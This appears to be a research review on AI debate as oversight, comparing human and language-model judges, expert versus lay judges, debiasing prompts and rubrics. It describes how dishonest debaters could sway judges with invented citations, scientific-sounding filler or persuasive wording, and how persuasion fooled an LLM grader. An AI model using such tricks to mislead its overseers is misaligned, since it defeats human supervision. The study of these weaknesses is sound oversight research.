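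The comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable. Khan and colleagues had every judge work under each protocol and varied which questions went with each protocol, so differences in training can't explain the gap between the two. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy late in their study, when judges had more experience overall but less with consultants. The gap was still statistically significant after they adjusted for differences between judges, but only just (p = 0.049). Because all the judges in both studies had some training, either gap might be larger or smaller with untrained people.

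The experiments also provide little evidence about presentation. Khan and colleagues kept each debater's arguments between 70 and 150 words, and their software highlighted quotations in green if they matched the story and in yellow if they didn't. These safeguards gave judges something better than style to rely on, and in a survey partway through the study, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. When the researchers read all 161 wrong verdicts, they did not list style among the causes. The most common problem in debates was that the honest debater had chosen poor quotations.

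Michael and colleagues attributed 8% of their judges' wrong verdicts in debates to rhetoric and style, 13% to superficial behaviour, and 38% to failing to notice a clear argument. There were only about 24 wrong verdicts, so the first two figures represent two or three debates each. Reading transcripts may also miss much of the effect of style, since judges often can't tell that a confident tone has moved them. It would not find cases where the judge was right because the honest side happened to sound better. Rewriting the debates without the stylistic cue, as in a perturbation audit, would have caught both kinds of influence.

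Even with feedback after every case, a judge would need a lot of practice to learn a cue's value from experience. Each of Khan and colleagues' judges saw only 12 debates during the practice week. If exactly one side cites references in each debate, and citing references has nothing to do with being right, there is still a 39% chance that the citing side will be right in at least eight of the 12 or wrong in at least eight. A judge who learns only from results would then see a pattern that isn't there. Over 200 debates, a split as uneven as two to one would almost never happen by luck.

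Trainers can avoid most of this problem by choosing the practice cases deliberately. If they put invented references on the correct side in exactly half of the debates, judges will see no link between references and truth in the results, and the trainer can point this out. This suits cues that deserve no weight. If a cue carries some information, such as a debater's confidence, it should have the same likelihood ratio in the practice cases as in the debates the judge will later decide.

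A proper trial of such training would need at least three groups: judges who practise with feedback, judges who practise on the same debates without it, and judges who don't practise at all. The second group is necessary because practice alone made raters more accurate in McCusker and Hauenstein's study. Afterwards, all three groups would judge new debates in a crossed test, to show whether feedback had taught judges to discount a cue or only to distrust it.

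Feedback is also hard to provide once judges are doing real work. Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, notes that people who score written exam answers should get frequent feedback, according to theories of how people acquire skills, but rarely get it immediately because preparing it takes too much effort. Attali proposes having a computer select some of the answers to use for feedback. Feedback on debates is even harder to provide, because developers most need judges for questions whose answers nobody knows. Developers could mix in debates on questions with known answers, but they would have to keep making new debates with the latest debaters. Otherwise, the judges would be learning to spot the habits of models that have since changed.

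## Comparing experts with lay judges

Instead of training judges, developers could recruit people who already have the relevant skills. They might choose someone who knows the subject of the debate, such as an economist for a question about prices, or someone who weighs competing arguments for a living, such as a court judge. However, the economist may never have had to choose between conflicting accounts of the same facts, and the court judge may know no economics.

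Subject knowledge and judging experience might also help in different ways. Someone who understands percentages can check the sums about the coat without having to assess the citation. An experienced judge who can't do the sums might still have learned that a confident citation proves little.

### What subject knowledge changes

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, one of the main psychological theories of persuasion, predicts that experts will give less weight to presentation than novices do, and more weight to the quality of the argument. According to the model, people examine an argument's content when they are able and willing to, and otherwise rely on cues such as its length or the speaker's credentials. Subject knowledge makes people more able to examine content. But people can also use what they know to defend what they already believe, so experts won't necessarily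 be impartial.

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave short explanations of psychological findings to 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some versions of both explanations added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which did nothing to explain it.

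All three groups preferred the good explanations. Novices and students rated bad explanations more highly if the explanations mentioned the brain, but experts did not. Irrelevant neuroscience also lowered experts' ratings of good explanations. A little knowledge may even have made people more vulnerable. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reports that the students on the neuroscience course were more attracted to the irrelevant neuroscience than the novices were.

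Later research has mostly confirmed the effect in lay people. Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments and found that the effect was mild, and that it influenced how satisfying people found an explanation more than it influenced mock jurors' verdicts. In experiments with 385 college students, Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of both good and bad explanations, and that adding brain scans made no further difference. The effect may not extend to other sciences. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (2025) reports three preregistered experiments that found no similar benefit from jargon such as irrelevant chemistry in an explanation of biology.

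### Less impressed, but no more discerning

The most informative replication for debate is *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024). In its online study, 430 people each rated good and bad explanations, with and without neuroscience, in a crossed design, using a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers also asked about qualifications, from no school diploma to a professorship in neuroscience or a related field.

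The table gives the estimated effect of the neuroscience sentence on the odds of a higher rating, calculated here from the published model. A figure of 2 means the sentence doubled the odds, and a figure below 1 means it reduced them.

| Qualification | Participants | Effect of neuroscience on the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| No high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| High school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
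| General university degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| Degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| Postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

The model assumes the effect changes steadily from one level to the next, so the individual figures are rough. In the same model, a good explanation had twice the odds of a bad one. For people with only a high school diploma, adding neuroscience to a bad explanation therefore made up for its being bad.

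Professors and postdocs had the opposite weakness. They clearly preferred a good explanation without neuroscience to a bad one with it (3.4 times the odds), but barely preferred a good explanation with neuroscience to a bad one without it (1.2 times). A debater could exploit novices by adding scientific-sounding filler to a false answer, while an honest debater who added the same filler would lose credit with experts. The experts may not have been overcorrecting, since an irrelevant sentence makes an explanation slightly worse, but it doesn't make a good explanation as bad as one that only restates the finding.

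The elaboration likelihood model predicts that experts will also respond more to the quality of an explanation, but Väth and colleagues found no clear evidence of this. Across all participants, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, and the gap didn't grow significantly with expertise. Some people with years in academia rated mere restatements a 2 or a 3. Only 84 participants had a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field, so the study could have been too small to detect a moderate improvement.

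Other results are more favourable to experts. *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019) recruited 580 people with graduate training in philosophy or one of six sciences. According to Väth and colleagues, its expert participants rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66, a gap about three times as wide as in their own study. The studies used different explanations, so some of the difference may come from how obvious the bad ones were.

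### Choosing between two explanations

In these studies, people rated explanations one at a time. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins also ran an experiment closer to debate, in which 255 undergraduates and online workers saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and either chose the more satisfying one or called them equal. They chose the good explanation in 63.5% of trials when neither explanation mentioned the brain, 72.0% when both did, and 51.7% when only the bad one did.

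This fits the earlier algebra, in which a cue does no harm if both sides use it. Direct comparison didn't protect people when only the bad explanation used the cue. The experiment had no version in which only the good explanation mentioned the brain, so it can't show whether some participants distrusted neuroscience in general.

The undergraduates were more affected than the online workers. Weisberg and colleagues suggest that people studying the mind and brain may give more weight to any mention of them. Participants explained their choices, and in 84% of the comments that mentioned the brain, they counted it in the explanation's favour. One undergraduate objected that naming the frontal lobe only identifies where the processing happens. A debate judge who noticed this could dismiss the cue without knowing much neuroscience.

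### People who judge for a living

Court judges often have to decide a case after hearing something they must disregard. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), tested how well sitting judges could do this in hypothetical cases. The judges had difficulty disregarding information such as demands made in a settlement conference and conversations protected by lawyer-client privilege, even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves. On this evidence, judicial experience doesn't remove the difficulty that mock jurors have with instructions to disregard information.

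Wistrich and colleagues found some exceptions. Judges could ignore information that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to a lawyer. They could also ignore what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had had good enough grounds for it. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), a blog post summarising the research, reports that in one case 20.7% of the judges who had heard a statement and suppressed it convicted the defendant, compared with 17.7% of those who had never heard it. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

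Familiarity with the task might explain these successes, since judges regularly decide whether a search was lawful. But they also regularly deal with privileged conversations, which did influence them, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. The judges may also have been more willing to enforce some rules than others, as mock jurors are.

Kahan and colleagues (2016), in *‘Ideology’ or ‘Situation Sense’?*, tested a different irrelevant influence, the politics of the people in a case. They gave legal problems to 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. One problem asked whether an officer had broken the law by alerting a family-counselling centre, which was pro-choice in one version and pro-life in the other. Only the centre's politics differed between the versions, so this was a counterfactual perturbation, but it changed a fact in the case instead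 of the style of an argument.

Kahan and colleagues found that members of the public judged the pro-choice and pro-life versions of the problem differently. In the pro-choice version, 52% of participants with egalitarian, individualist values and 53% of those with hierarchical, communitarian values found a violation. In the pro-life version, the two groups diverged, with 60% of the egalitarian individualists finding a violation. Judges and lawyers largely agreed on the legal problems whatever their own values. Law students divided along the same lines as the public, but less sharply.

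The judges were as culturally divided as the public on contested issues such as climate change and marijuana legalisation. Their professional judgment protected them from this division only when they were reasoning about law. Kahan and colleagues attribute that protection to "situation sense", the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's term for a trained perception of what matters in a legal problem. But the study measured agreement, and judges who agree may still be wrong. It also didn't vary how well anyone argued, so it can't show whether judges resist confident or elegant prose.

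People who are good at analysing arguments can still be influenced by presentation. Academic philosophers evaluate arguments professionally, but the order in which they read moral dilemmas affected their judgments about as much as it affected other academics' judgments.

### Ratings of AI answers

Two papers from 2026 studied the kind of text that debate judges would read. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants' ratings of AI answers rose by 5.56 points for each standard deviation of extra length, after adjusting for the prompt, the model and the answer's position. Lists and headings were associated with an increase of 1.93 points. These are associations, and longer answers may have been more useful. When people later chose between two answers from the same model, weights estimated from their earlier ratings predicted their choice only 54.8% of the time. *What Wins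 a Vote?* (2026) examined votes on Compar:IA, a public website backed by the French government where people compare AI answers. Bold text and varied vocabulary were most consistently associated with winning.

Neither study had an answer key for judging accuracy. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) did, and it varied the length of both correct and incorrect AI answers. Participants recognised correct answers most often when the answers were of medium length (81% of the time). Across all answers, correct and incorrect, judgments were also more accurate for medium-length answers than for short ones, but long answers had no comparable benefit. Participants were much more accurate when the AI was right than when it was wrong, which suggests that they were inclined to accept what they read. In consultancy, that inclination would lead judges to accept wrong answers.

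Experts have judged AI answers too, but in studies with different aims. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked practising attorneys to compare legal work that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys favoured the piece intended to be better in about 67% of pairwise judgments. The study had no lay judges, so it's unclear how much their legal knowledge contributed. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had experts rate advice on well-being, but in its second study the researchers deliberately left the lengths of the answers unmatched, so a preference for one source could partly reflect length.

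*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) included both therapists and general users as judges. Both groups rated AI answers above answers written by therapists, and people who correctly identified the AI answers still gave them higher ratings. The AI answers may have been better, or their clear and encouraging style may have impressed both groups. Despite their high ratings, the therapists were reluctant to recommend AI for anything beyond general information.

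Experts and users may also value different things. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) collected ratings of four AI systems' advice to people whose abusers use technology against them. Participants found advice from a system called Aimee the easiest to follow and were most confident about following it. But Aimee wrote only two of the 22 responses in the comparison that experts had rated "perfect", while GPT wrote ten. The participants were rating how easily they could act on the advice, while the experts were rating its quality, so this difference doesn't show that an appealing style misled the participants.

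None of these studies both varied a presentation cue and compared experts with lay people on the same answers. Giving both groups the same crossed test would take fairly little extra work, since several of these projects already had the answers and the expert raters.

### Who becomes an expert

Even a perfect comparison of experts with lay people wouldn't show that expertise caused the difference in their judgments, because people choose their professions, and universities and employers choose whom to admit and hire. Experts may also be older, more educated or more interested in the material.

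Suppose 400 of 1,000 students read carefully and ignore irrelevant neuroscience, while the other 600 are easily impressed by it. If 30% of the careful readers and 5% of the others earn doctorates, careful readers will make up 120 of the 150 doctoral graduates, or 80%. Among the 850 students who stopped earlier, 280 are careful readers, or 33%. A survey would show a gap of 47 percentage points even if the doctorate had taught nobody to read more carefully.

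The problem particularly affects the experiments on neuroscience. Väth and colleagues recruited volunteers through online links. The youngest participant was 16, so some of those without a diploma may still have been at school. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested their three groups in separate studies. The students saw explanations both with and without neuroscience, while each novice or expert saw only one kind.

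Kahan and colleagues' evidence is somewhat stronger because they gave the same judges both legal and political questions. If judges were simply more intelligent or even-tempered than other people, one might expect them to be less divided about climate change too. The difference between law students and lawyers also suggests that training or experience matters, since both groups had chosen law. But some students never become lawyers, and the students belonged to a younger generation. To measure the effect of training itself, researchers would need to assign it at random, as in the experiments on training raters.

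### Questions beyond the judge's knowledge

Debate is intended for questions that the judge couldn't answer alone, and subject expertise is hardest to find for those questions. On a question that no economist can answer, an economist is partly in the position of a lay judge, with enough background to find technical language familiar but not enough to check every claim. Such a judge may be more easily swayed by irrelevant technical detail, since students on the neuroscience course were more attracted to irrelevant neuroscience than novices were.

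Recursive debate could make some expertise useful again. If the debaters narrow a dispute about a medical treatment to one statistical step, a statistician could judge that step without knowing whether the treatment works. The developers would need to know which kind of expert to call, and a human expert would still have to be able to check the step.

The judges' impartiality in Kahan and colleagues' study was limited to legal reasoning, so it's doubtful that it would carry over to arguments about chemistry or software, even though judging experience might suit debate better because it doesn't depend on knowing the answer. Experience also doesn't always produce skill. *Why the Empirical Study of Non-philosophical Expertise Does not Undermine the Status* describes research in which experts outperform novices in fields such as meteorology, chess and livestock judging, but generally not in clinical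 psychiatry, financial advice or long-term political forecasting. The usual explanation is that people in the first group of fields get direct feedback on their decisions, as when a weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Debate judges would often lack such feedback.

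## Experiments that tell language-model judges to ignore presentation

Developers can instruct a model judge far more easily than they can train a person or recruit an expert. To test an instruction, they add it to the judge's prompt, run the same items with and without it, and compare the verdicts. The model doesn't remember the first run, so each item serves as its own control. Experiments on jurors can't do this, because jurors who heard the same trial again would remember it.

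### Four ways of prompting a judge

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, researchers at the bank Capital One tested three judges: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and Google's smaller open model Gemma 4 26B. For each of seven biases, the judges evaluated 500 items, most of them choices between two answers. In one item, the question is what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The correct answer is that nothing in particular happens, while the incorrect answer cites an invented 2021 paper as evidence that phones die.

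The standard prompt asks the judge to pick the correct answer, avoid bias and be as objective as possible. The second prompt adds a bias-aware instruction. For citations, this instruction warns that "Fake citations, unverifiable references, and academic jargon do NOT make an answer more correct" and tells the judge not to penalise an answer for lacking references or sounding unsure.

In the third method, self-critique, the judge first decides under the standard prompt. The same model then receives the question, the answers and its choice, and writes an analysis of whether a named bias influenced that choice. Finally, it reads the analysis and decides again. The fourth method is the same, except that the analysis is written by RBD-8B, a small model that another team had fine-tuned to detect biased judgments.

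The standard prompt already asks for objectivity, so the comparison measures only the added effect of naming and describing a cue.

### Large gains on citations, none on formatting

The table shows each judge's accuracy on four presentation cues.

| Cue | Judge | Standard prompt | Bias-aware instruction | Self-critique | External critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 81.2% |
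| | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% | 77.6% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% | 61.8% |
| Confident tone | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 91.4% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| Formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 88.6% |
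| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% | 97.2% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% | 89.4% |

The instruction worked best against invented citations, raising accuracy by about 12 points for two judges and 24 for Gemma. It also helped against a confident tone, where the two judges with room to improve each made 18 fewer mistakes in 500 items. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a drop that large.

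On formatting, all three judges did slightly worse with the instruction, by two to four items out of 500. These differences are too small to mean anything, because simply rerunning Claude's self-critique in a separate check moved its scores on the seven biases by up to 0.8 points, or four items. The changes on length were also small and went in both directions. Gemma had plenty of room to improve on length, but it made 118 mistakes under the standard prompt and 123 with the instruction.

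Across all seven biases, the instruction raised accuracy (or, for answer order, consistency) in 13 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in seven, although the researchers describe the gains as consistent. Results were also mixed for the three biases missing from the table. A warning about pleasant, encouraging language raised accuracy by 4.4 points for Claude and 2.3 for Gemma, but did not help gpt-oss-120b.

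Citations and length may differ because a judge can ignore a citation and still read the claim attached to it. The length test uses mathematical word problems, where the extra words are part of the working. A judge that picks the longer, wrong solution may favor it for its length or may have missed the mistake in the arithmetic. A warning about length can help only with the first problem. Comparing the results with the judges' accuracy on the original solutions would help to separate the two, but the paper reports accuracy only with the cue present.

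### Why self-critique missed so many citations

Claude got 106 of the 500 citation items wrong under the standard prompt. The instruction corrected 62 of these mistakes, and self-critique corrected 28. The published accuracy figures imply that the instruction also changed three correct verdicts to wrong ones, while self-critique changed none.

The main weakness of self-critique was that the critic had to judge whether the verdict was biased, when it would have been more useful to judge whether it was wrong. In one item, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism had confirmed. The correct answer, worded hesitantly, was that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The incorrect answer was that Wakefield had documented a link between vaccination and autism. Claude, as judge, chose the incorrect answer. As critic, it then pointed out that the journal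 had retracted the paper and that the research was fraudulent. But it concluded that the judge had probably preferred this answer because it addressed the question more directly, so it reported no bias and the judge kept its wrong verdict.

The critic's prompt encouraged this by telling the critic to report bias only on clear, specific evidence and to classify ambiguous cases as unbiased. When the biased answer also has other merits, it is nearly always ambiguous whether bias caused the judge to choose it. The bias-aware instruction avoids the problem because the judge receives it before choosing and never has to explain an earlier choice.

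On length, however, self-critique worked better than the instruction. It cut Gemma's mistakes from 118 to 42, while the instruction left them almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that a fixed warning isn't enough when a bias depends on the content of the answers. In a maths problem, a judge that writes out its reasoning may also redo the calculation and find the error, which would help even if length had never influenced it.

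Extra calculation probably doesn't fully explain the improvement. In another test, the researchers asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one. This critic also reasoned step by step, but it raised accuracy on length only from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named length. On citations, it achieved about a third of the gain that came from naming the bias. A critic given definitions of all seven biases, but not told which applied, reached 97.8% on length and matched the critic told which bias applied on citations. Developers may therefore be able to list the likely cues without predicting which one a debater will use.

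The researchers also tested whether Claude was reluctant to criticise its own verdicts by telling it either that the earlier verdict was its own or that it came from another model. Accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points, so such reluctance doesn't explain the missed citations.

### A critic trained on other biases

RBD-8B's developers trained it on answer order, length, claims of majority support and emotional tone, but not on citations, confidence or formatting. Its advice on these three new cues lowered accuracy in five of the nine combinations of judge and cue, including formatting with all three judges. The researchers conclude that its training on the first four biases didn't transfer reliably to the others.

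Its training could explain this. A model trained on thousands of examples of length bias may learn to recognize that bias without learning how to check whether irrelevant features in general influenced a verdict. When the formatting is unfamiliar, the model's analysis may be wrong or irrelevant, and the judge may still change a correct verdict after reading it.

Lack of training can't explain all the results, however. RBD-8B raised all three judges' accuracy on citations, even though it hadn't been trained on them. It had been trained to detect the effect of answer order, but it made all three judges less consistent when the order was swapped. Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders 83.7% of the time without RBD-8B and 60.4% of the time with it. RBD-8B analyses each order separately, so it may have changed the judge's verdict in one order and not in the other.

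RBD-8B did help with length, and gpt-oss-120b did better with RBD-8B's advice than with self-critique. The researchers acknowledge that a version of RBD-8B trained on the new cues would probably do better. The comparison shows the risk of using a specialised critic against cues its developers didn't anticipate, and debaters rewarded for winning have a reason to find such cues.

### An instruction that describes the right answer

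In the tests for citations, confidence and formatting, the wrong answer always had the cue, and the correct answer was rewritten to sound casual, hesitant or plain. The instructions told the judge that an answer written in just this way might well be correct. A judge that took this as a hint to prefer such answers would have scored very well, although the instructions didn't tell it to prefer them. Jurors in New Jersey may have drawn a similar inference from the trial judge's long warning about eyewitnesses.

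Self-critique never turned a correct verdict on citations into a wrong one, but this doesn't show that it avoids overcorrection. The test was one-sided, so a judge that had started to distrust every citation would have produced the same result.

The five recent language models in Lukassen and colleagues' audit marked down padded answers when the prompt told them to ignore length. This is some reason for concern, though the instruction may not have caused it.

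The problem is older than the current models. In 2024, Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Bias of Large Language Model Evaluation*, asked GPT-4 to score answers twice, once for overall quality and once for superficial qualities such as fluency, length and an engaging tone. They then put both scores on the same scale and subtracted a fraction of the second from the first:

$$\text{corrected score}=\text{quality score}-\alpha\times\text{polish score}$$

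Suppose a polished wrong answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.9 for polish, while a plain right answer gets 0.7 and 0.3. With α at 0.5, the right answer wins by 0.55 to 0.35. Now suppose the right answer is the polished one, with 0.9 for both, and a plain wrong answer gets 0.5 and 0.2. The right answer still wins with α at 0.5, by 0.45 to 0.40, but loses with α at 0.8, by 0.18 to 0.34.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar trade-off in GPT-4's verdicts. The best version of the correction raised average accuracy from 59.4% to 66.4% on four sets of answers designed to mislead the judge, but lowered it from 88.0% to 83.5% on ordinary answers. Increasing α beyond 0.8 reduced accuracy on both. They concluded that polish is partly a sign of quality and that a judge shouldn't ignore it completely. The ordinary answers were a useful check because a judge that simply penalized polish would have done worse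 on them.

### What the judge could do without the cue

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, reported the judges' accuracy before and after adding the cue. The five judges included DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model (a model trained to write out long working before it answers). The researchers added false claims that an expert, or most people, supported a wrong answer. These claims are closer to the invented reference in the coat example than to tone or layout.

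The study tested three remedies. The first was an instruction at the start of the prompt that named four biases and gave advice such as not trusting a claim merely because an expert had made it. The second was a shorter self-reflection prompt that named no bias and asked the judge to check its own reasoning and adjust if necessary. The third gave the judge five worked examples for each bias. The table shows the five judges' average accuracy on general questions, where people had marked the better of two answers, and on chemistry questions with ten options.

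| False claim | Questions | No claim | Claim added | With instruction | With self-reflection | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert support | General | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% | 78% |
| Expert support | Chemistry | 55% | 39% | 53% | 55% | 51% |
| Majority support | General | 64% | 47% | 66% | 57% | 74% |
| Majority support | Chemistry | 50% | 50% | 48% | 58% | 54% |

The first two columns of figures suggest that the instruction's results were uneven because the claims had lowered accuracy much more in some rows than in others. Expert claims lowered the judges' accuracy by 16 points in chemistry, and majority claims lowered it by 17 points on general questions. In both cases, the instruction brought accuracy back to about where it had started. In the other two rows, the claims had barely lowered accuracy on average, so the instruction had little to restore. This is a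 simpler explanation than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that instructions work better for questions of preference and self-reflection for questions of fact.

Judges varied widely around these averages. On chemistry questions with expert claims, GPT-4o fell from 53% to 38% and recovered to 53% with the instruction. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 51% to 20% and recovered only to 24%. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 91% to 78%, then reached 85% with the instruction and 87% with self-reflection. Long reasoning didn't prevent the bias, but it may have made self-reflection more useful.

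The results for worked examples are suspiciously good. With a false expert claim present, the examples raised the judges' accuracy on general questions to 78%, compared with their original 65% with no claim. Ignoring a claim should at best return a judge to its original accuracy. The examples may have made the judges more careful in general, or taught them that the endorsed answer is wrong. Judges could easily have learned the latter, because the expert and the majority both support a wrong answer in the published examples.

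One result is hard to explain even that way. Llama 3.3 answered 35% of the chemistry questions correctly without any claim, but 81% when the prompt included a false majority claim and the worked examples. If its mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong options, knowing that one of them was wrong could raise its accuracy to only about 42%. Something else in the prompt must have helped, unless the figure is an error.

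### One test with the cue on both sides

*Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, tested a debiasing prompt in a crossed design, mainly as a comparison for a new training method. The researchers gave two small Qwen3 models questions with one correct and one incorrect option, and attached false or true claims of expert support to either option.

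| Judge | Prompt | No claim | Claim on correct answer | Claim on wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Standard | 68.2% | 69.9% | 61.3% | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Debiasing | 62.4% | 66.3% | 54.1% | 12.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Standard | 66.2% | 69.5% | 60.5% | 9.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | Debiasing | 40.9% | 44.7% | 39.4% | 5.3 points |

The debiasing prompt made both models less accurate, both when there was no claim and wherever the claim appeared. The larger model's accuracy fell below the 50% it could have achieved by guessing, and it probably often failed to give a usable answer. The prompt also narrowed that model's gap between the two sides, so it would look successful if only the claim's influence were measured.

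These models are much smaller than the judges in the Capital One study, and a long list of principles may have confused them. Their results don't show that the same would happen to Claude, but they are a reason for developers to test an instruction on items without the cue before using it, especially if a weak model will be supervising a stronger one.

### Telling a judge to resist persuasion

Researchers can also warn a judge about persuasion in general. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive language to mathematical solutions containing deliberate mistakes and had Qwen 2.5 14B grade them. They told the model to ignore attempts to win a higher score and to grade only the quality of the solution. This partly reduced the effect of some kinds of persuasion but didn't work against others. Asking the model to reason step by step tended to make persuasion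 more effective, because the model often included the persuasive language in its justification.

Every solution in this test was wrong, so a judge that became more sceptical of all solutions would also have appeared to succeed. Hwang and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of the instruction's failures than of its partial successes.

### Debate transcripts

The judges in these experiments saw finished answers rather than debates, so no opponent pointed out that a citation was invented. On many items they could also rely on their own knowledge. The Capital One researchers think their prompts work because large models have already learned about these biases and how to judge fairly, but don't apply that knowledge by default. Claude can ignore an invented paper about phone batteries and rely on what it has learned about phones. A debate judge that hasn't read the story under discussion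 has no such knowledge, so telling it to judge "based on the factual content alone" helps much less.

Khan and colleagues tried to improve model judges of debates, but they didn't compare a bias-aware instruction with a prompt that lacked one. They gave GPT-4 Turbo up to four solved debates as examples, which raised its accuracy by about six percentage points, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo got worse. Debates that human judges had decided wrongly were no more useful as examples than randomly chosen ones. Kenton and colleagues found no significant benefit from worked examples.

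Asking GPT-4 Turbo for three verdicts on each debate and taking the majority also raised accuracy by four points, but slightly reduced it in consultancy. Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' debates between people. The model improved when trained to output only the correct answer, but got worse when trained to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. None of these tests measured whether the judge had become less sensitive to presentation.

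In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer arguments, so the researchers limited the debaters' word counts instead of warning the judge. They did tell the judges to trust only quotations that software had checked against the story and marked as verified. The model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations anyway, and the researchers revised the prompts to reduce this. The instruction was unusually easy to follow because a visible label showed the judge exactly what to discount, whereas no label separates a debater's confident tone from the claim it accompanies.

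## Rubrics compared with overall verdicts

Researchers call a scoring form with separate marks an analytic rubric, and a single overall decision a holistic verdict. A rubric lists what the judge should look for, unlike bias-aware instructions, which list what to ignore. In theory, the judge can't give marks for a presentation cue that isn't on the form.

### Scoring the coat both ways

A holistic judge reads the two arguments about the coat and names the better one. Suppose the judge instead fills in a general-purpose rubric, marking five criteria from 1 to 5. This judge has noticed that the polished argument gets the second percentage wrong.

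| Criterion | Plain argument (right) | Polished argument (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 2 |
| Relevance | 5 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 5 |
| Clarity | 3 | 4 |
| Depth of reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 20 |

The polished argument loses three points on accuracy for a mistake the judge spotted, but it gains five for looking more thorough and better explained, so it wins by two. A judge asked for an overall verdict who had noticed the same mistake could have answered "no".

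A rubric designed for debates can instead ask, of each disputed claim, whether the evidence supports it.

| Disputed claim | Evidence offered | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The cut brings the price down to 96 | A fifth of 120 is 24 | Yes |
| The cut takes off what the increase added | Both changes are 20 per cent | No, because the second 20 per cent is of a higher price |
| Equal percentage changes always cancel | A book that the judge can't look up | No |

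The judge then rejects any answer that depends on an unsupported claim, so "yes" loses. The form has no line for length, tone or layout. The rule must cover only the claims an answer needs. If the judge counted unsupported claims instead, it would overcorrect by penalizing an honest debater who gave the right sums and then added an unnecessary reference to Hartwell.

Debate suits this kind of rubric because each side has a reason to point out the other's weak claims. Elasky and colleagues' judges benefited from debate when they treated the critic's objection as a claim to check, which is roughly what the form requires. But a form can't correct a judge who believes that equal percentages cancel. A judge with no firm view may also mark the second claim as supported because the polished argument sounds confident, so the cue still affects the verdict through that mark. This is the halo error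 that trainers of workplace raters try to prevent.

### Judges that reweight the criteria

A judge can also fill in the rubric but still give some criteria far more weight than others in its verdict. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, looked for this hidden weighting in model judges. The judges compared various models' answers with GPT-4's and stated a preference on each of five criteria (completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness) and overall. The prompt didn't say how much each criterion should count.

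The researchers then calculated how closely the models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. Averaged over four judges, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Feuer and colleagues concluded that the judges prioritized style and completeness over the other criteria.

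A halo effect could produce the same correlations. If a judge forms an overall impression and then scores style to match it, the style and overall scores will correlate almost perfectly, even if style had no effect on the impression. The correlations are also across models rather than single answers, and models that write well may also tend to get their facts right.

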